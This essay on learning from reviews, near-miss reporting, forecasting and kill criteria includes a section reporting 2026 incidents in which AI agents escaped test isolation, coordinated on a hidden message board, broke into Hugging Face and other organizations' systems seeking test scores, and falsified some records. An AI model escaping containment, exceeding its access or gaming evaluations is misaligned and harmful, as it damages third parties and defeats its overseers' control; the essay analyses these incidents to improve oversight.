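The Army opened the center at Fort Irwin in the early 1980s. A brigade of several thousand soldiers comes for a few weeks and fights a resident opposing force, which trains there all year and usually wins. Weapons fire harmless lasers, and sensors record the hits. Experienced officers and sergeants from outside the brigade follow it through each battle, and within hours they lead reviews at every level from the platoon upwards. They ask four questions:

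1. What did we intend to happen?
2. What actually happened?
3. Why was there a difference?
4. What will we keep doing, and what will we change?

In *Learning in Action*, David Garvin of Harvard Business School reported that the Army aims to spend about a quarter of the time on the first two questions, a quarter on the third and half on the fourth. Groups left to themselves can easily spend the whole meeting arguing about what happened.

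Objective records shorten that argument. The facilitator can show where each vehicle was, play back the radio traffic and list who hit whom. The written order for the battle establishes what the unit intended. Without it, people tend to remember their intentions as closer to the actual outcome than they were.

The facilitator mostly asks questions, since soldiers are more likely to act on a fault they have found themselves. The Army's *A Leader's Guide to After-Action Reviews* (1993) tells facilitators not to grade the unit. Soldiers of any rank may speak, partly because people hide mistakes from those who can punish them, and partly because the commander may have seen very little. For example, a private in the leading vehicle may be the only survivor who knows why it stopped.

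Suppose a tank company attacks a hill at dawn. The artillery was supposed to lay smoke at 06:00 but laid it at 06:20, after the company had lost half its tanks on open ground. In the review, the commander blames the artillery. The radio log shows that his company requested the smoke at 05:58, on a frequency that had been replaced overnight. A radio operator says he was on guard duty at midnight, when someone handed out the new frequencies, and nobody gave him a copy. The company decides that no vehicle will move until every operator has read the frequency back. It tests the rule two days later, when it attacks again.

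### Lessons that nobody applies

A company can change its own radio drill overnight, but Army-wide changes take longer. In the late 1980s, RAND Corporation researchers analysed records from many battles at the training center and found that attacks rarely succeeded when the reconnaissance had gone badly. No single review could have shown this pattern, because each unit saw only its own few battles. The research helped persuade the Army to replace battalion scouts' armoured vehicles with lighter, quieter ones.

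The Army set up the Center for Army Lessons Learned in 1985 to collect findings of this kind. Ten years later, the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how all the services used their lessons. Its report, *Potential to Use Lessons Learned to Avoid Past Mistakes Is Largely Untapped*, found that units kept repeating the same mistakes in exercises and real operations, and that the services seldom checked whether a correction had worked.

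A database of lessons is easy to neglect because nobody has to open it before starting work, whereas the tank company's tanks can't leave until someone has followed the new rule. In *Learning in the Thick of It* (2005), Marilyn Darling, Charles Parry and Joseph Moore found that the opposing force at Fort Irwin treats a lesson as learned only once it has changed what people do in a later battle. Unlike visiting brigades, the opposing force has the advantage of fighting on the same ground month after month.

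### How much reviews improve performance

After-action reviews have better evidence behind them than most decision-hygiene practices. In 2013 Scott Tannenbaum and Christopher Cerasoli combined 46 samples and found that people and teams who held reviews outperformed those who didn't. The average effect was d = 0.67, meaning that the two groups' averages differed by 0.67 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with a review does better than about 75 percent of people without one.

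Tannenbaum and Cerasoli translated a d of 0.67 into an improvement of roughly 20 to 25 percent, but the percentage depends on how much people's scores vary. Suppose the average score without reviews is 50. If the standard deviation is 10, a d of 0.67 raises the average to about 57, a 13 percent improvement. If the standard deviation is 20, the same d raises it to about 63, a 27 percent improvement.

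Nathanael Keiser and Winfred Arthur found a somewhat larger effect, d = 0.79, in a 2021 meta-analysis of 61 studies. Their most consistent finding was that reviews worked well when they combined objective performance records with a focus that matched the task, with teams reviewing teamwork and individuals reviewing their own work.

People usually hold reviews after something goes wrong, but Shmuel Ellis and Inbar Davidi found a benefit in reviewing successes too. In a 2005 study, they followed two groups of Israeli soldiers through several days of navigation exercises. One group reviewed its failures and successes after each day, and the other reviewed only its failures. The soldiers who reviewed both improved more. At the start, both groups had richer explanations for their failures than for their successes, probably because people seldom ask why something worked. The study was quasi-experimental,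 so another difference between the groups, such as a better instructor, could explain some of the result. In a later experiment, Ellis and two colleagues found that after a success, it helped most to look for what people had done wrong.

Many of the studies in both meta-analyses involved training tasks, such as treating a simulated patient or flying a simulated mission. Participants did the task, reviewed it, and soon did a similar one. Strategic work offers few chances to apply a review so soon, since a research group with a two-year agenda gets a single result, and by then half the staff may have changed.

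One result is also weak evidence about whether the decision was good. Suppose good agendas succeed 60 percent of the time and bad ones 40 percent, and the group initially considers both kinds equally likely. A single success raises the probability that its agenda was good from 50 percent to only 60 percent. Seven successes in ten tries with the same kind of agenda would raise it to about 84 percent. The soldiers in the navigation exercises were closer to the second case.

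A group can review the smaller events within a strategy, such as a hiring round, a paper's first month or a failed experiment. It can also review whether the reasoning behind the strategy itself was sound given what people knew at the time, provided someone wrote that reasoning down before the outcome.

### Near misses

Accidents are too rare to provide many lessons, so some industries also review events that almost became accidents. Aviation learned to do this after December 1, 1974, when a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a Virginia mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an approach clearance. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

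The FAA responded with a confidential reporting programme, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports in 1976 through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Its analysts remove names and other identifying details, warn the industry about urgent hazards and publish a monthly bulletin. A pilot who files promptly can also avoid an FAA penalty for an unintentional violation, though not for a crime or an accident.

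The system has received more than two million reports. Because people choose what to report, the reports can't show how common a hazard is, but one report can be enough to show that it exists. The system's design also addresses the fear of punishment that kept many crew members silent in Bienefeld and Grote's survey.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment and, between July 11 and 13, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI had already seen several near misses. In late May, one of its teams noticed an agent using an unauthorized message board and reaching the internet when it shouldn't have. On June 27, a security alert led responders to one of the tests, but on-call staff advised them that they didn't need to stop it. On July 5, after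 an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of a shared internal service.

Responders repaired the service after the July 5 incident, and the tests resumed on July 7. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders handling the incident didn't grasp the significance of the agents' message board, although another team had seen agents using one six weeks before. The responders had answered the Army's second question and part of the third. They knew what had broken, but not why agents in supposedly separate tests were working together. Rebuilding the service happened to clear the message board, and by July 8 the agents had made a new one.

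A later analysis found a cause that repairing the service could not remove: agents that couldn't succeed honestly kept looking for other ways to get a passing score. The test contained 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 accounted for 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack.

OpenAI did not discover the break-in itself. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on July 20 and announced this on July 21. In *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026), Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology urged OpenAI to share far more, "so we can learn from it rather than blowing past it".

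### Four reviews

OpenAI published a technical report on August 26, the same day that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Meanwhile, the disclosure had led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) revealed that Anthropic's Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations during tests that were supposed to have no internet access. Anthropic published a deeper review in September.

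| Review | Who ran it | What they examined | Time taken | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Staff, with the security firm CrowdStrike and outside lawyers; a board committee had oversight | The company's own systems and records | 36 days from disclosure to report | Tighter isolation, wider monitoring, new rules for raising alarms |
| METR, August | Two METR staff and one from Redwood Research | About 1,300 records of agents' work, over 70,000 messages and files | Six days on site, over three visits | Outside its remit |
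| Anthropic, July | Staff, with the testing firm Irregular | 141,006 test runs | Seven days from start to report | Cyber tests stopped; more monitoring and stricter checks on vendors planned |
| Anthropic, September | Staff | About 481 million transcripts, plus experiments on the models | Published 41 days after the July report | New tests for these behaviours before release |

OpenAI's investigators had the widest access to the company's systems, but their report concentrates on technical lessons. The company conceded that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and said it was still reviewing how its staff had responded to them. An Army facilitator would probably have spent the most time on that question. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) put the missed warnings in its headline.

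Some of the changes do address how people respond. OpenAI said its monitors now page staff at any hour about the most serious alerts. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. On June 27 the test continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it, but under the new rule uncertainty would be enough. OpenAI also promised to define which behaviours staff must escalate and who may halt a test, and in the meantime it stopped training the model mainly responsible. It estimated that its new monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from this incident.

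### What METR could see

METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, mostly about which models took part, what they did and how they reasoned. The investigators could not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how its training had produced the behaviour, or whether its planned fixes were adequate. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, although METR stated that it had noted any omissions important to its conclusions. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

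According to The Decoder, METR acknowledged that a full investigation, including of the root causes in training, could take weeks or months. A single two-day visit would have produced a less accurate account, but OpenAI invited METR back. On the first visit, the investigators had about 285 records of agents' work, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the limits of this sample, OpenAI provided a much fuller set, and the investigators substantially revised their report.

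The two organizations also emphasized different motives. OpenAI said a primary driver of the incident was agents looking online for solutions to their tasks. METR concluded that the attack on Hugging Face seemed mainly aimed at learning how the test was scored. OpenAI's account includes that motive too, but the difference in emphasis affects the choice of fix, because hiding the answers would not stop an agent that is trying to learn how the test is scored.

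METR disclosed that its staff worried a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. This worry affected some of their drafting choices, though they stood by their conclusions. The NTSB, which investigated Flight 173, doesn't depend on an invitation because it has legal authority to obtain an airline's records. METR's investigation was still clearly better than a company reviewing itself alone, but the company chose the investigation's limits.

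The records were also less reliable than the Army's. Agents had falsified parts of roughly 7 percent of the records that METR evaluated, though only in small, easily spotted experiments. There was far too much material for three people to read, so they gave most of it to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR found that these AI readers often adopted the point of view of the agent they were studying. It noticed no deliberate lies but couldn't rule them out. The Army uses facilitators from outside the unit to avoid this kind of sympathy.

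### A fast review and a slower one

Anthropic began its search on July 23, stopped all its cyber tests that day and had found three incidents by the next day. On July 27, it notified the two affected organizations it could reach. OpenAI's disclosure had led Anthropic to find break-ins that neither organization had detected. This is how near-miss reporting is supposed to work, although real harm had already occurred in both cases.

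Anthropic cited a "blameless postmortem culture" and said it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible, even though an outside partner had built the tests. It also judged the incidents closer to operational failures than to a fault in the models' alignment, because Claude had been told there was no internet access and appeared to believe that the real systems were part of the exercise.

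Six weeks later Anthropic withdrew that judgement. It said it should have "avoided making such strong claims" about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements, and that wanting to disclose quickly had limited its first analysis. It now thought the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had been reckless about possible harm. While assembling records for METR, which it had asked to investigate, Anthropic found a fourth incident that its first search had missed.

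In the slower review, the researchers returned a model to an earlier point in the incident, changed the evidence it saw, and let it continue, which no Army facilitator can do. Clearer evidence that the targets were real barely changed what Claude Mythos 5 did until that evidence was unambiguous.

They also reran an apparent success. In July, an internal research model had stopped its attack after recognizing that the target was real, which Anthropic found somewhat encouraging. In most of the reruns, the model kept attacking, so the original stop may have been luck. Reviewing successes helped the soldiers in Ellis and Davidi's study, and in this case it removed a reason for optimism.

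The July review was still worth doing because it led to stopping the tests and warning the victims. A company under pressure can reasonably establish what happened in a week if it sets a date to examine why and treats its first answer as provisional. METR's agreement with Anthropic gave its investigators an initial eight weeks and access to employees, who could share confidential information, compared with six days on site at OpenAI.

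### Smaller incidents at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) is closer to a near-miss report. It covers unintended actions Claude took on real websites, such as submitting a sensitive form or working around a data access restriction. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal impact, notified the agencies and briefed the White House. It presented the report as part of an effort to publish more often about its models' behaviour, instead of waiting for a new release.

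IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) describes a Claude model that sent a police department a tip about a homicide, offering information it could not have had. The model left the name and contact fields blank.

Anthropic's main change afterwards was to cut live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. It had already added a system, described in its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that blocks attempts to escape a test environment and alerts a person.

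The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, made a similar change after its own incident. In August it reported that a Claude model had taken unauthorized actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of 43 test runs. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, as was its standard practice at the time. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), allowing internet access is no longer the institute's standard practice.

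OpenAI, Anthropic and the institute each restricted internet access after their own incidents. A shared, confidential reporting system might have spread the warning sooner, perhaps as early as May, when OpenAI's team first saw agents getting online. Companies would be more willing to report to a body that can't fine them, for the same reason pilots would rather report to NASA than to the FAA. The companies would also have to trust that body with information a rival could use.

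### Reviews in smaller groups

Small AI safety groups rarely have newsworthy incidents, but they do have disappointing projects. *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022) is Redwood Research's unusually frank account of one. The team had tried to build a system that would never produce text in which someone was injured. They reported that they had fallen well short of that goal and made much less progress than they had hoped, and that their main training method hadn't reduced the failure rate on ordinary samples. They did not claim that the method doesn't work, since their own training choices might explain the result.

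MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, publishes retrospectives on its cohorts, with survey results and planned changes. Like the opposing force at Fort Irwin, it runs much the same event again within months and can see whether a change helped. A group that does a different project each time has to look for the parts that repeat, such as recruiting participants, running experiments or getting a draft reviewed.

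Suppose a research group of 12 finishes one project a month and spends 45 minutes reviewing it. The review takes nine of the group's roughly 2,080 monthly person-hours, or 0.4 percent. Someone who didn't work on the project asks the four questions, with the original plan on the screen, and the director speaks last. The group picks one change, names a person to make it, and writes it into the checklist or template for the next project. Scheduling the review when the project starts makes it harder to skip, because by the end everyone will already be busy with something else.

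The group can begin each review by asking whether anyone made the change from the previous month. If the answer is no three times in a row, the group is only collecting lessons and would do better to spend the next 45 minutes making one of the old changes than looking for a new one.

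## Written predictions and decision journals

In a decision journal, people record their reasons for each important decision, the alternatives and the results they expect, so that they can revisit their reasoning in an after-action review. If they state the expected results as probabilities, they can later score them against what happened. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, has collected such forecasts from its grantmakers since 2016 and has published a review of the accuracy of those forecasts.

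### What people forget once they know the outcome

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable once it has happened. *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) gives the example of a voter who, in August 2008, gives Barack Obama a 60 percent chance of becoming president. After Obama wins, the same voter puts the August chance at 80 percent or more.

The bias can take three forms: people misremember what they predicted, believe that the outcome had to happen, or believe that they knew it would. A written forecast corrects the first, since the voter can look up the 60 percent. It may not correct the other two, because she can still decide that Obama was always going to win. Roese and Vohs note that considering other explanations for an outcome reduces the bias, so also listing reasons things might turn out differently should help.

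Hindsight also makes people judge one another unfairly. In another of their examples, a manager hires someone with solid credentials and recommendations, the new employee does poorly, and senior managers then find "warning signs" that she should have noticed. To know whether she should have, they would need to check how many successful employees showed the same signs.

Even people who know the odds tend to judge a decision by its result. In 1988, Jonathan Baron and John Hershey found that people rated the same medical decision more highly when the patient survived. Bad luck is common enough for this to matter. A grantmaker who funds five independent projects, each with a 40 percent chance of success, has about an 8 percent chance of seeing all five fail. If she wrote down the 40 percent estimate beforehand, her director can at least see that she knew the projects were risky.

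### An entry for a funding decision

An entry can fit on half a page. In this invented example, a grantmaker at a foundation is deciding whether to fund some software:

| Part of the entry | What she writes on May 4 |
|---|---|
| Decision | Give a four-person team $300,000 for one year to build software that monitors AI agents. |
| Alternatives | Two years of funding, a $50,000 pilot, or nothing. |
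| Reasons | The team's last tool found real faults, and two AI companies say they want this one. |
| Doubts | Both referees are former colleagues of the team's leader. Nobody on the team has run a project this large. |
| Predictions | 90 percent: they hire an engineer by September 30. 70 percent: they release a working version by February 1. 20 percent: an AI company reports using it by May 1 next year. |
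| Scoring | A colleague who didn't work on the grant will score the predictions next May. |

Suppose the team hires its engineer but releases nothing by February, and no company uses the software by May. The grantmaker can use her written reasons to help work out why. If the release was late because the team couldn't manage a large project, she had noticed the right problem but given it too little weight. If it was late because the two companies withdrew their help, she should ask next time how firm such offers are.

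### The Brier score and calibration

Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, proposed the usual way of scoring probabilities in 1950. An event that happened counts as 1 and one that didn't counts as 0. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecasts and these outcomes, so lower is better:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (forecast − outcome)²

The grantmaker forecast 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, and the outcomes were 1, 0 and 0. Her squared errors are 0.01, 0.49 and 0.04, which average 0.18. Someone who forecast 0.5 every time would score 0.25. About nine tenths of her error comes from the 0.7 forecast for the late release.

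The score also gives forecasters a reason to be honest. Someone who thinks an event has a 70 percent chance can expect a score of 0.21 if she says so, but a worse 0.30 if she claims to be certain.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events occur. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70 percent of the events she gives a 70 percent chance will happen. Measuring calibration takes many predictions. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster makes ten independent predictions at 70 percent, there is about a three in ten chance that five or fewer will come true, making her look badly overconfident, or that at least nine will, making her look badly underconfident. A few dozen predictions spread over several levels of confidence may leave fewer than ten at each. If she makes a hundred predictions at 70 percent, the share that comes true will usually be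 between 61 and 79 percent.

Good calibration is also not enough. In a place where it rains on half of all days, a forecaster who says 50 percent every morning is perfectly calibrated and useless. She also needs resolution, the ability to give higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't. The Brier score combines the two:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + variability

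Variability depends only on how often the events happen, and it is 0.25 when half of them do.

### The Good Judgment Project

The largest experiments on improving forecasts took place in a tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency that serves US intelligence. Starting in 2011, five university groups competed to predict world events, such as whether Italy's prime minister, Silvio Berlusconi, would leave office before January 2012. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports on the tournament's first two years, which covered 199 questions.

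The project recruited over 2,000 people for the first year and randomly assigned them to work alone or in teams, with or without training. The training took about 45 minutes and taught people to check how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and avoid overconfidence. In the second year, the project also put 60 of the best first-year forecasters into teams of 12 and called them superforecasters.

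These are the average scores in the second year, on questions that stayed open for at least a month. The project used a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, so the table halves its figures to make them comparable with the others here:

| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.23 | 0.195 | 0.13 |
| Alone, trained | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
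| In teams, untrained | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| In teams, trained | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

In the middle two weeks, training alone reduced forecasters' error by about 8 percent, working in a team without training by 18 percent, and the two together by 28 percent. The gain from training is small, but large for 45 minutes' work, and it appeared again in later years, with individuals' scores improving by 6 to 12 percent over the four years of the tournament. But forecasters who came back for another year did no better than newcomers, which suggests that making predictions and seeing the scores isn't enough to improve.

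The superforecasters' lead has several possible causes. The project chose them for their accuracy, teamed them with other good forecasters and gave them a flattering title. They also worked harder, making 7.8 predictions per question, compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams.

The project then combined the individual forecasts statistically. Its best method gave more weight to better forecasters and recent forecasts, and pushed the average towards 0 or 100 percent. The last step makes sense when forecasters have different evidence. If several independently reach 70 percent, their combined evidence may justify about 85 percent. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner write that the project beat the combined forecast of a control group by 60 percent in the first year and 78 percent in the second. Those figures include the gains from training, teams and talent, so they don't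 show how much the statistical method added.

### Beyond a year

Questions in the tournament stayed open for an average of 102 days and a maximum of 418, so the results provide little evidence about longer forecasts. Tetlock had earlier reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that 284 experts were overconfident across about 28,000 predictions. In *Superforecasting*, he adds that their accuracy declined towards chance for events five years away. Some subjects may be easier to forecast. In 2023, Tetlock and other co-authors reported that specialists outperformed generalists in forecasting nuclear proliferation up to 25 years ahead, but not in forecasting changes to national borders.

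Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, tried to find out how accurate forecasts made at least ten years ahead had been, but learned little, partly because so many were too vague to judge.

Skill at forecasting geopolitics also didn't carry over to AI. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that superforecasters and the general public underestimated the previous 18 months of AI progress more than AI experts did. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd also underestimated progress. He predicted that AI would score 32 percent on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, but it had scored 94 percent by September.

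### Whether decision journals work

Nobody seems to have tested whether people who keep a decision journal make better decisions than people who don't. The Good Judgment Project tested training and teamwork, but everyone in it recorded forecasts, including the comparison groups, so it didn't test the effect of recording them. Smaller experiments have found that feedback on past forecasts can improve calibration. A journal provides that feedback only if the writer later checks the predictions against what happened.

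Giada Di Stefano, Francesca Gino, Gary Pisano and Bradley Staats tested written reflection with new employees in training at Wipro, an Indian technology company. For ten days, one group stopped work 15 minutes early to write about the day's lessons, while a control group kept working. The writers scored about 23 percent higher on the final test. This is only indirect evidence for decision journals, because the employees wrote about what they had just learned, made no forecasts, and were tested within weeks. In 2025 Harvard revoked Gino's tenure after finding research misconduct, which she denies, in four papers other than this one. The study would be worth repeating before anyone relies on it.

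The main reasons to keep a decision journal are therefore that hindsight bias is well documented and that writing an entry takes little effort.

### Open Philanthropy's predictions

Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety, global health, farm animal welfare and other causes, began recording numerical forecasts in early 2016, according to its *Internal Forecasts*. The form staff fill in to recommend a grant has an optional section for predictions, each with a probability and a date. One prediction gave a 70 percent chance that a grantee would have staff in at least two European countries besides the UK by January 2018.

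Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, reported that staff had made 2,850 predictions by March 2022 and scored 743 of them as true or false. The average Brier score was 0.217, somewhat better than the 0.25 they would have earned by always saying 50 percent.

Staff were well calibrated over most of the range. For example, 12 percent of the events they gave a chance of 10 percent or less happened. But only slightly more than half of the eight predictions made with more than 90 percent confidence came true, so presumably five did. If each had a 90 percent chance, five or fewer would come true about 4 percent of the time. That looks like overconfidence, but Prieto examined ten ranges of probability, and at least one result this unusual would appear by chance about a third of the time. The Good Judgment Project's forecasters were also least reliable when they were most confident,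 which makes overconfidence more likely here.

Resolution was the weaker part, at 0.037. About half the events happened, so variability was close to 0.25, and the overall score of 0.217 implies a calibration error of only about 0.004. Perfect calibration would have improved the score only to 0.213. To do much better, staff would have to learn more about each question, and they typically spent only seconds or minutes on a forecast. Prieto was unsure whether more research would be worth their time.

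The scores cover only 743 of the 1,345 predictions that had come due by March 2022. Staff had marked 115 of the others "not assessed" and had yet to score 487, many of which were waiting for a decision on renewing the grant. If these 602 had averaged 0.25, the overall score would rise to 0.232. The person who made a prediction usually scored it too, and could unintentionally choose easy questions or interpret an unclear result generously.

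Prieto also found that forecasts several years ahead were about as accurate as shorter-term ones. But staff chose their own questions and may have avoided hard long-term ones, so this doesn't show that the distant future is easy to predict.

The practice has lasted ten years. Coefficient Giving ended its separate Forecasting Fund on March 30, 2026, but it still makes some forecasting grants through other funds, and its grantmakers often write predictions about their own grants. It doesn't appear to have published new accuracy figures since 2022. The habit probably survived partly because predictions take little time. If each took two minutes, all 2,850 took 95 hours over six years. Scoring was harder to keep up, as the backlog shows, and a busy organization can postpone it without anyone noticing.

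Other funders have had similar trouble. GiveWell collected 660 forecasts it had made between 2021 and 2023, but only 198 had results. It considered its score reasonable but concluded that the exercise still needed a lot of work.

### Easy questions and gamed scores

Someone who chooses her own questions can improve her score without getting better at forecasting. Suppose a grantmaker's ten predictions have an average score of 0.22. She then predicts, with 98 percent confidence, that each of ten grantees will still exist next month, and all ten do. Her average score improves to 0.11. The Good Judgment Project avoided this problem by comparing each forecaster with others who had answered the same question. A small organization can do the same by having three colleagues forecast every large grant.

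Forecasters can also influence the outcome. One Open Philanthropy forecaster predicted an 80 percent chance that staff would want to renew a grant, a decision that partly depended on the forecaster. Someone who wants a grant approved may exaggerate its chances of success, and bonuses tied to the Brier score would encourage forecasters to pick easy questions. It seems safer to use the scores for private feedback and have a colleague judge whether each prediction came true.

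Even an honest scorer can struggle with an unclear question. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster decided that AI had disproved a prediction that it couldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal, then found the answer more ambiguous than expected. Such ambiguity is best caught while writing the question, so it helps to have a colleague read the draft and say what would count as a yes.

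### Claims that come due too late

The predictions that an AI safety organization can easily score tend to be about hiring and deadlines. Its most important beliefs are about when transformative AI will arrive or whether a line of research will reduce the danger, and by the time anyone can score those, it may be too late to change plans.

People can instead forecast intermediate signs, which are events within the next year that are more likely under one view than another. Suppose a group thinks AI is equally likely to automate most AI research by 2028 or to take much longer. It puts the probability that companies will report a certain speed-up by December at 80 percent under the first view and 30 percent under the second. If the speed-up appears, the probability of the first view rises to 73 percent. If it doesn't, the probability falls to 22 percent. An event that is 90 percent likely under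 both views would not change the odds, however easy it was to score. The group can also decide beforehand to end a project if a particular result occurs.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) contains an unusually long list of such signs. The scenario describes AI development from 2025 until AI far surpasses humans in late 2027, with figures for revenue, computing power and test scores. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the most likely single year for human-level AI, but their median forecasts were later.

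AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) grades the scenario's figures for 2025 by estimating how fast each quantity was moving compared with the scenario. If revenue took nine months to reach the level predicted for six, for example, it would be moving at 67 percent of the predicted pace. Overall, progress was at roughly 65 percent of the predicted pace. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, was 74.5 percent in mid-2025, against a forecast of 85 percent. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's forecast of $18 billion.

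The overall figure depended on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, so the project averaged within categories first. A plain average would have given 75 percent, and the median was 84. To its credit, the project disclosed this and chose a method that made its scenario look less accurate. But anyone grading a long list of forecasts would do better to choose the method before seeing the results.

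Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their estimate had risen to between 70 and 90 percent by August 2026. Part of the rise may come from their dropping some old predictions, including the mid-2025 test scores. They acknowledged several misses. China had not merged its AI projects as the scenario described, the leading companies' security was weaker than predicted, and the results of a survey measuring public attention to AI had barely changed. They wondered whether they had chosen the wrong survey, which is a fair question but also an easy excuse after a miss.

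In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. From these estimates, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. The scenario had not predicted that level until five months later. In August, the chance of so large an effect by November had been less than 4 percent under even their most aggressive model.

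Events with a 4 percent chance do happen, and METR's estimate is rough. METR would not have been surprised by a speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. But if the same event had a 30 percent chance under a rival model, the result would shift the odds towards that model by a factor of at least 7.5. The forecasters began looking for faults in their own model and moved their dates earlier. In August the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given even odds that AI would surpass the best human AI researchers before 2029. By November all of them thought this would probably happen in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down.

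## Deciding in advance when to quit a project

A kill criterion is a condition, set in advance and usually with a date, under which a team will stop a project. It goes further than a written prediction because it commits the team to act if the result is bad. A team at X, a division of Google's parent company Alphabet, set a cost limit at the start of a project to make fuel from seawater and closed the project when it could not meet the limit. Two expeditions on Mount Everest in 1996 had an equally simple rule for turning back, but most of the climbers ignored it.

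### Fuel at five dollars a gallon

The seawater project, called Foghorn, extracted carbon dioxide from the sea and combined it with hydrogen to make a liquid fuel. Kathy Hannun, who led the project, explains how the team chose its limit in *Three things I learned from turning seawater into fuel* (2016). A new fuel could compete at about $8 a gallon in the most expensive markets, such as Scandinavia. Distribution, marketing and profit would take $3 of that, which left $5 for production. The team agreed to stop if it could not get production costs down to $5 a gallon within five years.

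The team then devoted about half of its work to estimating costs. One member, who had modelled costs for oil refineries, made sure the estimates included maintenance, labour, taxes and overhead. After two years the fuel looked likely to cost about $15 a gallon, according to Greentech Media's *How Google Is Using Moonshots to Solve Climate Change*, while gasoline had fallen to about $3. Hannun closed the project before the five years were up because the model showed that the team would not reach $5 in time.

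She still found the decision hard. A breakthrough might always be close, so the team kept asking whether to persist. She concluded that people nearly always have to end a project based on probability, without being certain.

Foghorn was a weak test of kill criteria because the estimate was three times the limit, and a team with no limit might have given up too, though perhaps later. The fuel also needed early-stage research that X was poorly placed to do, which gave Hannun another reason to stop. The limit probably helped most at the beginning. Because it was a price, the team studied costs before building a larger prototype, which Hannun thinks saved a great deal of time and money.

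X also makes stopping fairly painless. Hohne (2021), in *Quitting = optimism?*, reports that the Foghorn team published its research for others to use and that Hannun moved on to a geothermal heating project, which became an independent company. X also ended a project to build a device that collects drinking water from air (X, 2022). The device had to produce water for one cent a litre, among other criteria. Progress was promising, but showing that the device could meet the criteria would have taken much more work.

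### Two o'clock on Everest

Rob Hall and Scott Fischer each led a team of guides and eight paying clients up Everest in May 1996. Roberto (2005), in *Teaching Business Leadership Using Non-Business Case Studies*, describes a schedule in which climbers left their highest camp at night, hoped to reach the summit by midday, and had to be back in their tents before dark. Both leaders knew that people find it hard to turn back near the summit, so they set a rule that anyone who could not reach it by two o'clock should go down. Nearly all the team members, including both leaders, reached the top after two. A blizzard caught them on the way down, and five people died, including Hall and Fischer.

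Nobody on the mountain had the standing to hold the leaders to the rule. Hall had told his clients, "I will tolerate no dissension up there." He meant to prevent arguments when he ordered someone to turn back, but he also discouraged clients from objecting when he was running late himself. Neil Beidleman, a guide on Fischer's team, had serious doubts about climbing past midday, but he considered himself only the third guide and kept quiet, much as first officers often do in the cockpit.

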